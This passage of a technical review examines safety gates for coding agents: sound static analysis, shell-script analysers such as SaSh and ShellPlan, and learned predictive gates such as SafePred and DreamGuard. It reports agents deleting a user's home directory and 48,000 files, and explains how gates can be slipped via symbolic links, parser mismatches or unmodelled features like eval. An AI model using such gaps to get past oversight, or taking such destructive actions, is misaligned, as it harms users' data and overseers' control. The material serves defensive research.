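path = base + "/data"
if path.startswith("/work/tmp/"):
    shutil.rmtree(path)
```

A rule that every path passing this check is `under(/work/tmp)` would fail the condition on abstract steps, even though it would make the proof succeed, because some paths that pass the check lead outside `/work/tmp`. In a path, `..` means "go up one directory". If the file contains `/work/tmp/../../srv`, then `path` is `/work/tmp/../../srv/data`, which begins with the right characters and passes the check. The operating system goes up two levels from `/work/tmp` to the root of the disk, then deletes `/srv/data`. In this domain, `any` is the only description that covers all the paths passing the check, so the gate still has to block.

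*Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (2021) describes a prefix-suffix domain, which records the longest beginning and the longest ending shared by a set of strings. In that domain, the check establishes that `path` begins with `/work/tmp/` and ends with `/data`. Both facts about the text are correct, but neither limits where the path leads.

The proof requires the script to resolve the path before checking it. Python's `os.path.realpath` follows the path through the file system and returns an equivalent path without `..` or symbolic links.

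```python
path = os.path.realpath(base + "/data")
if path.startswith("/work/tmp/"):
    shutil.rmtree(path)
```

The analyser now has to track both where a path may lead and whether it is resolved. A resolved path's text gives its actual location, so a rule that infers under(/work/tmp) from the prefix check is sound for resolved paths.

| After this step | Where `path` may lead | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
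| `base + "/data"` | any | no |
| `os.path.realpath` | any | yes |
| check passed | under(/work/tmp) | yes |

The deletion stays within `/work/tmp` whatever the file contains, so the gate can allow the script. If the check omitted the final slash, `/work/tmp-old/data` would pass, so the sound description of the path would be the broader under(/work).

Removing `..` from a path's text can still give the wrong location, because a symbolic link makes one file appear under the name of another (*TOMOYO Linux*, 2026). If `/work/tmp/x` is a link to `/srv`, then `/work/tmp/x/data` contains no `..` but leads to `/srv/data`. TOMOYO, an access-control system for Linux, works out the absolute path from the kernel's own data structures rather than from the text it receives.

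Some analysers accept the weaker check, which uses only the text of the path. *QLCoder* (2025), a paper on a system that generates static-analysis queries, includes a query for Java programs that unpack archives. The query treats path normalization followed by a `startsWith` test as proper validation. Java's normalization doesn't resolve symbolic links on disk, so a link could still lead out of the extraction directory.

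An analyser needs a separate rule for each library function. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) gives an example in which a program makes its base directory absolute, joins a file name from the user to it and opens the result. A name such as `../../etc/passwd` leads out of the directory because the program cleaned up only the base, not the joined path. To detect this, an analyser must model how the functions that join paths, make them absolute and open files behave and interact. Python's `os.path.join`, for example, discards the base if the second part begins with a slash.

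The proof for the corrected script also assumes that no other program replaces a directory with a link between the check and the deletion, and that `shutil.rmtree` removes any links it finds without following them. In the case of the 48,000 files, by contrast, the agent's script reportedly followed junctions out of the mirror. If an analyser's rule for that script's deletion step had ignored junctions, the analyser would have produced a false proof that the deletion stayed inside the mirror.

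*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes the same kind of check for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The analyser computes an over-approximation of each script's effects and checks whether B(s,a) ⊆ P, with the skill's declared capabilities as the policy P. The descriptions are richer than in the example above because they include text patterns for paths and network host names.

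### Why a sound analyser must reject some safe programs

A better domain or rule can often remove a particular false block, but no analyser can remove them all. For any program Q that has no effects of its own, we can write a script that runs Q and then deletes `/srv`. The script is harmful exactly when Q finishes, so a gate that always reached the right verdict in finite time could determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it.

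Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result about programs that produce sets of whole numbers. If some of these sets have a property and others don't, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has that property. A log of effects can be encoded as numbers, so "never deletes anything outside `/work/tmp`" is such a property.

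Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that always finishes, never allows a harmful program and never rejects a safe one. A gate has to give a decision on every program, so it must always finish. If it is also sound, meaning it never allows a harmful program, it must reject some safe ones. It must reject infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, a designer could list them as exceptions and have the perfect analyser that the theorem rules out.

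Restricting the gate to programs that always finish doesn't avoid the problem, since Rice showed that the result also holds for functions that return a value for every input. For example, a script could read a number *n*, run Q for at most *n* steps and delete `/srv` if Q has finished by then. The script always stops, but whether any value of *n* makes it harmful depends on whether Q ever finishes. If *n* is known, running the script in a copy of the workspace settles the question, so the difficulty comes from having to cover every possible input.

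An analyser cannot in practice go through every state of a real computer. This is possible in principle because memory is finite, but one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

The theorem does not determine how often a gate will have to reject a safe program. Rice added that special methods exist for particular functions, and the scripts that agents write are not a random sample of all programs. *Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot's overview of the field, explains that sound tools that always finish are much harder to design than unsound tools that may not, and that making them complete as well is impossible. It adds that engineers have still built sound analysers with few or no false alarms for specific families of programs. The false-block rate for a particular kind of script therefore has to be measured.

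### Sound analysers and bug finders

Most static analysers in everyday use are not guaranteed to find every violation. They are designed to show developers real bugs without too many false alarms, even if that means missing some bugs. They often analyse loops incompletely. A sound analyser finds a description of a loop that holds for any number of passes, but a bug finder may examine only the first few. It would then miss the error in a script that deletes scratch files on its first nine passes and source code on the tenth.

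In *Towards security defect prediction with AI*, Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos (2018) ran four analysers on small generated C programs, some of which wrote past the end of an array. The sound analyser, Frama-C, uses abstract interpretation and did well on both precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of errors found). The other three had good precision but poor recall. A gate needs high recall because recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Each test program was a single short function, which favours a sound analyser.

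Even tools described as sound usually have gaps. Benjamin Livshits and nine co-authors argued in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that program analysis researchers should admit this. They knew of no sound whole-program analyser that could handle industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. They coined the word "soundy" for an analysis that over-approximates most language features but deliberately ignores a few that experts know are hard to analyse.

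A well-known example of a language feature that analysers commonly ignore is `eval`, a function in JavaScript and other languages that runs a piece of text as code. If a sound analyser cannot work out what the text will be, it must assume that the call may do anything. It can then prove very little about the rest of the program, and the number of possibilities makes it slow. A soundy analyser may instead assume that `eval` does nothing. Other commonly ignored features include reflection in Java, which lets a program look up and call code by name, and some uses of pointers in C. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so the guarantee of a tool that is "sound except for `eval`" may cover hardly any real programs.

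Livshits and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise for most purposes, including code editors, bug detectors and security analyses, but it is riskier for a gate. Suppose a Python script passes the contents of `target.txt` to `eval`. A sound gate would have to block the script, while a soundy one could allow it on the assumption that the call has no effect. If the agent is careless, the damage depends on how often harmful actions happen to use a feature the analysis ignores. An attacker who has planted instructions for the agent can choose such a feature on purpose, so the average miss rate is then a poor measure of the danger.

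A tool based on abstract interpretation isn't necessarily sound. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* calls abstract interpretation the formal core of popular analysers such as Semgrep and CodeQL, but the guarantee of soundness applies only if every abstract step covers everything the corresponding real step can do. Smaragdakis (2016) said in a talk that analyses which are sound for a restricted version of a language are typically not sound for the full language.

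### Astrée and the flight-control code

Restricting the language can still work very well when programs keep to the restrictions. Astrée, an analyser for C programs, is the standard example. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. These errors include dividing by zero, reading outside an array and producing a number too large to store. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time.

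The software had an unusually simple structure. Blanchet and colleagues (2003) explain that a tool generated most of the code from engineers' diagrams. Each program is one endless loop that reads the sensors, calculates, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The programs don't request new memory while running, and use pointers only to pass variables to functions. They don't use recursion (functions that call themselves), so the analyser can treat each function call as if the function's code stood in its place. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) list further exclusions, including backward jumps and C libraries.

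The engineers also had to state the permitted range of certain inputs and the longest time the system would run. The proof depends on these assumptions, so its guarantee does not apply if a sensor value falls outside its declared range.

Even for such regular code, precision took a lot of work. A simple interval analysis gives many false alarms about counters that record outside events, because it puts no limit on their growth. Each counter can increase at most once per clock tick, and the declared running time limits the number of ticks, so the team designed a domain that relates each variable to the clock. The analyser they started from already had this domain but still produced 1,200 false alarms on the main program. The team refined it on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that the alarms were false and trace their causes. The earlier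 domains gave no bound for the filters that smooth sensor signals, so the team added a domain for them. After this and other refinements, 11 false alarms remained, or 3 in some versions of the program.

Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that, for safety and industrial reasons, they must eliminate even the few false alarms that remain by fine-tuning the analysis. In programs this large, even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, resolving them by hand would take several person-years.

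The Airbus team could spend months adapting one analyser to one family of programs, while a gate for a coding agent receives a new script every few seconds. The C language defines what counts as a run-time error, but someone has to write the gate's policy. Most importantly, Astrée could exclude outside libraries, while a shell command does most of its work by starting other programs, such as `rm`, `git` or `make`. An analyser for shell scripts needs a sound description of each of these programs before it can prove anything about the script.

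## Static checks on shell commands and the assumptions they need

Shell commands are hard to check statically partly because they run external programs. The shell also works out a command's exact text only when the command runs, and that text can depend on the files on disk. A bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a computer games platform, involved all of these difficulties. The bug lay mainly in two lines that were far apart in the script.

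```sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# 342 more lines
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line should find the directory that contains the script. `$0` holds the name the user started the script with, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. `cd` enters that directory, `echo $PWD` prints its full path, and the shell stores that path in `STEAMROOT`. The last line empties the directory to make room for a new version.

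If the user starts the script as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove. `cd` fails because `update.sh` is not a directory, `echo` never runs, and `STEAMROOT` stays empty. The last line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. This bug wiped several users' file systems. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) use it in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* to argue that shell scripts need much deeper static analysis than they get.

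### Why the shell is hard to analyse

Expansion is the step that turns `"$STEAMROOT/"*` into a list of files. The shell replaces variables with their values, runs commands inside `$(...)` and inserts their output, and replaces patterns such as `*` with matching file names. It also splits unquoted text at spaces. If `X` holds `my path/`, the command `rm $X` gives `rm` two arguments, `my` and `path/`. An analyser that reads only the script's text can't generally determine how many files a command will receive, or which ones.

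Expansion also depends on the file system. Whether `cd` succeeds depends on what is on the disk when it runs, which earlier commands in the same script may have changed.

External programs are even harder to analyse. Their developers use different languages and often distribute only compiled binaries, so an analyser of shell code cannot follow execution into them. For each program, it needs a command specification that describes what the program may read, write or start, given its arguments.

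The most widely used checker, ShellCheck, avoids most of this by matching patterns in the script's text. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues gave it two attempted repairs of the Steam bug that differ by one character. The first deletes only if the directory is not the root of the disk, and the second deletes only if it is. ShellCheck did not recognize the first as safe or the second as certainly wrong.

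They propose an analyser that reasons about what a script does, using specifications for external commands and patterns for the text that passes between programs. For example, one faulty repair of the updater searches a system report for lines beginning with `desc`, but the report's line is labelled `Description`, with a capital. An analyser can compare the two patterns and determine that the search never finds anything. Where this reasoning is not precise enough, a monitor would stop the script just before a dangerous step. Their stated aim is a guarantee about all possible executions, which no shell analyser had yet achieved for real scripts.

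### ABASH and the number of words

An earlier tool, *ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007), applied abstract interpretation to one part of the problem. It analysed scripts for Bash, a widely used shell, by tracking how many separate words each piece of text might become after expansion. It recorded the possible counts as a subset of {0, 1, 2+}, where 2+ means two or more.

One script in their tests contained, in effect, this command:

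```sh
rm -rf $IMAGE/$1/var/tmp
```

`$1` is an argument from the user. An unquoted variable may expand to zero, one or several words, so ABASH describes it as {0, 1, 2+}. Fixed text such as `/var/tmp` is always one word, {1}. When two pieces join, ABASH takes the larger number from each possible pair, which gives {1, 2+} here. ABASH assumes that a programmer who joins pieces into a path wants a single word, so it warns that there may be more. If the argument contains a space, `rm` receives two paths, and the script may delete something other than the intended directory.

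ABASH also compares each command's arguments with a signature, which lists the program's options and marks those that take a value. A small script produced signatures for 85 standard utilities from their manual pages. ABASH uses a permissive default for programs without a signature.

Mazurak and Zdancewic tested ABASH on 49 scripts from public repositories and found bugs in 20 of them. They found none in 60 Ubuntu start-up scripts, which they expected to be well tested. ABASH gave spurious warnings for eleven scripts in each group, and checking all 109 took less than five seconds on a laptop of the time. They left out scripts that used features ABASH could not handle.

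ABASH makes no formal guarantee, although some of its rules, such as the one for loops, are sound over-approximations. Its designers thought that trying to guarantee the absence of even this class of bug would probably overwhelm users with false warnings. The tool also has no model of the file system. Counting words would not reveal the danger in the Steam script, because the variable is quoted and so counts as exactly one word.

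### SaSh and the search for disasters

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou et al., 2026) presents SaSh, which does find the Steam bug. SaSh uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown values and records the conditions under which each path is possible.

When SaSh reaches `cd` in the first line, it can't determine whether the directory exists, so it follows both outcomes. If `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` equals the new directory, and if it fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty. At the final line, SaSh looks up its specification for `rm`, which says that all the paths in the arguments are gone after a successful run. It then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to check whether any of those paths could be critical, such as the root of the disk. If `cd` failed, one of them is critical,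 so SaSh reports the bug.

The full updater has 450 lines and 83 explicit branching points before the deletion. With two outcomes at each, there could be about 10²⁵ paths. SaSh therefore starts with a quick pass that follows only one side of each branch, choosing the side with more potentially destructive commands. It found the bug in 4.8 seconds and did not report it in a corrected version.

The main test used 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs, from sources such as question-and-answer sites, GitHub and Debian's bug tracker. Six of the programs are labelled as cases involving Claude, including one in which Claude deleted a user's home directory.

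| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Bugs found after rewording the scripts, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Bugs still reported after their repair | 0 | 7 |

SaSh found 97 of the bugs within one second and 115 within a minute. It missed only one, in a Debian installation script that also deleted the directory the user had named when asked only to print a list of packages. Deleting a directory that the user names is often correct, so SaSh doesn't treat it as an error by default. A gate has the same problem when the policy doesn't record what the user wanted.

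SaSh's result of 115 out of 116 bugs probably overstates how well it would do on new scripts. The team derived its eight classes of error from a review of these same programs, and two scripts account for 30 of the 116 bugs. SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, which is better evidence that the method generalizes. But nobody knows how many other bugs those projects contain, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them.

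The zero in the last row covers only warnings about bugs that someone has since repaired, not warnings about harmless scripts in general. Lazarek and colleagues also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, but they report only how long the analysis took. It finished 77 within a second and 110 within a minute, and had not finished three after an hour.

SaSh is not presented as sound, and several of its design choices make it unsound. It assumes that a command either succeeds or fails as a whole, and it considers failure only where the script explicitly branches on the outcome. It runs most loops only three times. It treats any program it has no specification for as having no effects, so a gate built on SaSh would allow unknown programs, which a sound gate would have to block or escalate.

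The team calls this approach optimistic and gives a good reason for it, which is that almost any script is dangerous in some environment. For example, even the Steam updater could delete `/home` if someone started it in a certain way. An analyser that warned about every such possibility would flag most uses of `rm`, and its users would soon ignore it. The 2025 proposal was for guarantees covering all executions, but the team dropped that goal in the working tool to keep false alarms low.

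A gate checks one command on one machine, so it can look up the real values of variables such as `HOME`. SaSh, a tool for script developers, has to start with these values unknown because a script might run on any machine. Using the real values rules out many of the environments that would cause false alarms, but the behavior of external programs remains unknown.

### Learning specifications by running programs

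Experts wrote SaSh's specifications by hand, which is slow because a program may have dozens of options that change its effects. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that derives specifications by observing what programs do.

Caruca first gives a program's manual page to a language model, which returns a structured list of the options and the type of value each one takes. Ordinary code does the rest. It generates many combinations of options and arguments and pairs each with several starting conditions. For example, a path argument may point to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or a location where nothing exists. Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox, records the program's system calls, and compares the files before and after the run. It then summarizes the results as rules. One rule for `rm` is that running it with `-r` and `-f` on a directory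 removes the directory.

The number of option combinations grows very quickly, so Caruca tries at most four options at a time by default. In more than 665,000 commands from GitHub scripts, Lamprou and colleagues found only nine that used more than four. Even with this limit, `rm` requires 8.7 million test runs, and 24 of the 120 programs they tried would each take more than a day.

They compared Caruca's results with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and judged 59 to be correct. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that Caruca doesn't create. Most of the handwritten specifications came from systems that speed up scripts, so they describe properties such as whether a program can process parts of its input in parallel. Eighteen came from a bug finder that needs information about each command's effects on files, and Caruca matched all of them. One handwritten specification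 described `grep` as always handling each line independently, which is false when the option `-c` makes it count matching lines.

Caruca's specifications are probably good enough for finding bugs, but they are not proven bounds on a command's effects, because a finite number of test runs may miss some. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a version of `rm` that writes an extra file only when it receives five arguments, and Caruca would miss that file. Caruca also does not vary environment variables, and its file system model has no symbolic links, so its specifications would not have covered the link-like junctions in the reported loss of 48,000 files.

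### ShellPlan, a gate with a stated guarantee

ShellPlan is a gate for coding agents with a guarantee about both the processes a command starts and the files it writes. Li (2026) designed it in *ParseGap* after finding that a checker and a shell can parse the same text differently, so the checker approves one command and the shell runs another. To avoid this, ShellPlan interprets the text only once and never passes it to a shell.

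ShellPlan compiles the agent's command into a plan, a tree of simple commands with their arguments and the files their output goes to. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash and escalates anything else. Each program's name must appear literally in the command, so the gate can always identify the requested program.

It then compares the plan with the policy and with specifications for 20 common utilities, most of which read or search files. The specifications list what is allowed, and anything else is rejected. For example, the `sort` specification leaves out the option that writes the result to a file. A list of forbidden options would allow any dangerous option that its author forgot to include.

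If the plan passes, ShellPlan expands the variables and patterns itself, checks the resulting arguments again and starts each program directly through the operating system. Before it runs `git`, it also inspects the settings of every repository in the workspace, because those settings can make `git` start other programs. When a command sends output to a file, ShellPlan checks the path again as it opens the file and does not follow symbolic links. This guards against another process replacing a directory between the check and the write.

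Li states two theorems:

- Single interpretation: If ShellPlan rejects a command, it runs no part of it. If it accepts the command, every process it starts directly is either a step of the approved plan that has passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only tests that ShellPlan runs itself. No part of the original text goes to a shell.
- Effect containment: If every program in an approved plan has a specification, the only processes that start are the planned programs, ShellPlan's own tests and helpers chosen by trusted settings. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files written are approved output files, temporary files for `sort` and an index that `git` refreshes.

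The proof of the first theorem is an induction on the structure of the plan. The second theorem also needs two assumptions. One is that the inherited environment variables and the settings and installed programs outside the workspace are trustworthy, so an attacker controls only the files in the workspace and the text the agent reads. The other is that each of the 20 utilities behaves as specified when given approved arguments.

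Li tested the second assumption instead of proving it. ShellPlan matched the real utilities on whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value, although an earlier round of testing had found nine mismatches. In 765 recorded runs of `git` with approved settings, no unexpected program started. These tests support the assumption for the versions Li used, but later versions could behave differently.

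The implementation can also contain mistakes. Reviews of two earlier versions of ShellPlan found 14 security flaws, including an escape through hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Tests of the final version found one gap in its protection of directories that hold Git's internal data. ShellPlan failed to recognize one such directory whose contents were symbolic links, and allowed writes there. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for output files, which covers only the Git directories that ShellPlan recognizes.

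The theorems do not cover reading files outside the workspace, so a command the gate approves could display a private key stored elsewhere on the machine. They also do not cover commands that use up the machine's resources.

### What ShellPlan allows and what it costs

Li assembled 4,174 test commands that a read-only policy prohibits and ran each one in Bash to confirm that it broke the policy. ShellPlan admitted none of them. The test set contains fewer than 4,174 distinct kinds of attack, because 2,685 of the commands were produced by automatic variation and the six collections may overlap. The result agrees with a theorem that explains why the true admission rate should be zero, though the tests alone cannot establish that it is.

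The cost is the number of harmless commands that ShellPlan sends to a person, which varied greatly with where the commands came from.

| Source of the read-only commands | Commands | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of individual commands | 161 | 7.45% |
| Recorded agent sessions on SWE-bench Verified | 456 | 24.8% |
| Recorded sessions of OpenHands, another coding agent | 108 | 100% |

ShellPlan escalated every OpenHands command because each one began with `cd`, which it does not support. Across both sets of recorded sessions, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 escalations. Supporting these two commands would therefore remove most of the escalations in these sessions, and there seems to be no fundamental obstacle to doing so.

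ShellPlan's handling of commands that write files is a bigger limitation. Li tried 20 commands that change ordinary files in the workspace, under policies that permit such writes, and ShellPlan allowed two or four of them, depending on the policy. An agent under this gate would have to make most of its changes through a separate file-editing tool.

In a test with no person available to approve escalated commands, six leading models still completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks with the gate, compared with all 60 without it. When the gate rejected a command, they usually rewrote it in a simpler form. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 tasks with the gate, down from 33 without it. The gate took about a thousandth of a second per task.

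The guarantee does not hold if the policy permits programs that run the project's own code. Li tested a policy that also allowed `pytest`, which runs a project's tests. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan then admitted, 44 had effects that would break a read-only policy, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. The 348 that used only specified utilities had no such effects, apart from the index updates that the theorem mentions. Running tests is a large part of a coding agent's work, so developers will often want to allow programs that the proof does not cover.

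### What analysers without a guarantee miss

Instead of writing specifications, a developer might use an ordinary security analyser to check the code the agent wants to run. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Semgrep and Bandit, two popular analysers that mainly look for known patterns in code, find in Python programs written by language models. The programs measured all worked but were insecure, as judged by each benchmark's own tests or, for RiskyPy, by a language model.

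| Benchmark | Share of insecure programs flagged |
|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2–5.6% |
| BaxBench | 32.4–87.5% |
| RiskyPy | 80.0–93.8% |

The analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus because many of its weaknesses have no pattern that a rule can match. They did far better on RiskyPy, but its designers had kept only tasks for which an analyser flagged a model's solution. The highest figure for BaxBench is seven programs out of eight.

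Warnings from these tools were not very informative either. On RiskyPy, 47.6% of one model's flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all its working programs. Blocking every flagged program would have stopped secure programs at nearly the same rate as insecure ones.

Most of these weaknesses would let someone attack the code later, for example by sending malicious input to a web application, so the 95% is not an estimate of how many destructive commands a gate would miss. But the same two tools' detection rates ranged from about 5% to 94%, so a rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another. A gate's designer has particular reason to distrust a high rate on a benchmark whose cases were chosen with the analyser's help.

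### What a proof about `make clean` would leave out

A theorem doesn't remove this problem if it covers only the behaviour its designer thought to model. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, which checks packages that extend an agent. It uses signs in a package's text, such as web addresses and shell commands, to infer what the package can access, then compares this with the access the package declares. Bhardwaj proves that if the analysis reports no violation, the package cannot exceed its declared access.

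SkillFortify's reported scores nevertheless imply that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious packages in a benchmark. Bhardwaj explains that the guarantee covers only the modelled behaviours and "is not a claim that no malicious behaviour is present". Packages that build a command or web address as they run may need checks during execution.

ShellPlan has a similar limit for `make`, which it lists among the programs outside its second theorem. Under the read-only policy, it escalates `make clean`. If a developer's policy permits `make`, ShellPlan runs the command without bounding its effects, because it has no specification that connects the Makefile to those effects.

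Suppose an analyser could read a Makefile, find that the only command under `clean` is `rm -rf build/*`, and prove that `make clean` deletes only the contents of `build/`. The proof would still depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The installed programs are the expected ones | `rm` is a different program with the same name, and the analyser cannot read its binary |
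| The specification of `make` is correct | It covers the commands under `clean` but not those that `make` can run while reading the Makefile |
| Paths lead where their names suggest | `build` is a symbolic link to `src`, so the pattern `build/*` matches the source files |
| Nothing changes between the check and the run | Another process rewrites the Makefile |
| The policy matches the user's wishes | The user keeps the only copy of a finished release in `build/` |

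If the target also cleared a shared build cache on a remote server, the proof would need another assumption about that server, because the command on the user's machine may contain only the cache's name. The server's software determines which data to delete and whether anyone can restore it.

A gate can check some of these assumptions. Just before a command runs, it can check whether `build` is a link, compare the `rm` program with a known copy and prevent other processes from changing the Makefile. It cannot do the same for a compiled program that has no specification or a server that belongs to someone else. A sound gate must therefore block or escalate commands that depend on either, including harmless ones.

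## Using learned predictions to allow or block actions

Language models simulated the results of agents' actions in safety tests before anyone used such predictions to stop an action. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2024, GPT-4 simulated 311 tools that an agent might use. When the agent called a tool to delete a file or move money, GPT-4 wrote a plausible response, and no real file or account changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that this approach takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for real sandboxes.

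A simulator can also generate situations where an agent is likely to fail. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's requests are harmless but omit an important detail, and that its adversarial version creates situations where guessing wrong could do damage. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks. That is accurate enough for testing, because a person can discard the false alarms later, but a gate that allows or blocks live actions has to be right about the user's own workspace.

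Work based on ToolEmu also gave a reason to put a check outside the agent. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that models often recognize a risk when asked about it directly but fail to avoid it while carrying out a task.

### From forecast to decision

A predictive gate works in a loop. The agent proposes an action, a model predicts its consequences, and the gate compares them with the policy. If the gate finds no violation, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another action, which goes through the same steps.

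Suppose an agent proposes `make clean`, and the predictor's input includes a Makefile whose `clean` target deletes `src/`. The gate would block the command and return the reason, and the agent might propose `rm -rf build` instead. If the input didn't include the Makefile, the gate would probably allow the command.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs and websites by clicking and typing. A language model receives the task, a text description of the screen, the agent's plan, the proposed action, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts what will change on the screen and, in general terms, how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action might be hard to undo. In the same response, it lists the rules the action would break and suggests a safer alternative.

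A fixed formula turns the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs; otherwise, the agent revises both the action and its overall plan. The forecast and the verdict come from the same model response, so there is no independent check on whether the forecast is true or whether the verdict follows from it.

SafePred can use a general-purpose model without further training. Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,417 forecasts written by larger models. They collected these forecasts on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and then tested the small model on the same benchmark, so its 94% compliance score there may be too high.

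*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks a phone agent's actions before they run. Its model first screens the user's instruction for obvious malice. Before each tap or swipe, the model uses the current screenshot and the proposed action to predict the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent cannot revise the action.

The team built it by training Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images, on 148,000 examples. The examples were a mix of safety judgements and questions about what the next screen would contain. Recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, so the team had a language model write safe and unsafe examples for 100 popular apps.

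*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts an action's effects as numbers, with no written forecast. A small network takes a fixed-size numerical summary of the session so far and computes how the proposed action would change it. DreamGuard uses the result to estimate the risk that the action itself is harmful and the risk that the session is heading towards harm.

Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict a numerical encoding of the next observation. They then trained the risk estimates on sessions with labelled harmful steps. For the risk that builds up over a session, the target is 1 at the harmful step and, counting backwards, 1, 0.51 and 0.26 at the three steps before it. This teaches the network to raise this estimate before the harm occurs.

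DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. But DreamGuard doesn't produce a list of effects that a person could read or a program could compare with a written policy. It learns what counts as harmful largely from its training labels, so a developer with a different policy might have to retrain it.

To set DreamGuard's alarm thresholds, the team ran it on safe sessions and recorded the highest risk score in each. They then chose thresholds that only a fixed share of these scores would exceed. This limits false alarms on similar sessions, but it doesn't limit how much harm the gate misses.

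### What the three gates achieved

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. Compliance and completion can improve together because an agent that ignores a planted instruction can continue its task. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks.

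There is much less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or a password stored as plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a gate and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, the same as for the whole benchmark, but its other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 (25%) with SafePred, one more than without a gate.

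The tasks closest to a coding agent's work use the code editor VS Code, and the percentages correspond to 32 such tasks. SafePred raised the number that followed the rules from 29 to 32, while the number completed stayed at 7.

SafePred did far worse when Lin and colleagues tested it on recordings of tool-calling agents, flagging only 15% to 38% of the unsafe sessions across four benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since Chen and colleagues' compliance rate includes tasks in which the agent would have behaved safely anyway. Lin and colleagues were also testing a competitor outside the desktop setting it was built for. Even so, a score of 99% in one setting is evidently a poor guide to how many harmful actions SafePred would miss in another.

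Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Their main results combine several rates into weighted scores, from which the separate rates can be calculated:

| Agent model | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
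| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also caused the two stronger agents to fail more than a quarter of the harmless tasks they would otherwise have finished. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Ending the task at the first alarm probably makes the loss worse.

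In a separate test on 204 recorded phone sessions, SeerGuard's model missed 21 of the 102 unsafe sessions and flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones. The same test showed that getting better at predicting screens doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognizing danger. MobileWorld, which was built from the same base model but trained only to predict phone screens, answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the base model. But it caught only 51.0% of the unsafe sessions, compared with 63.7% for the base model.

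DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that also supplied its training data. On the held-out part, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe sessions and 3.7% of the safe ones, which is consistent with 26 of 27 and 1 of 27. With the same thresholds, it flagged 74% to 77% of the unsafe sessions and 10% to 29% of the safe ones on three other benchmarks.

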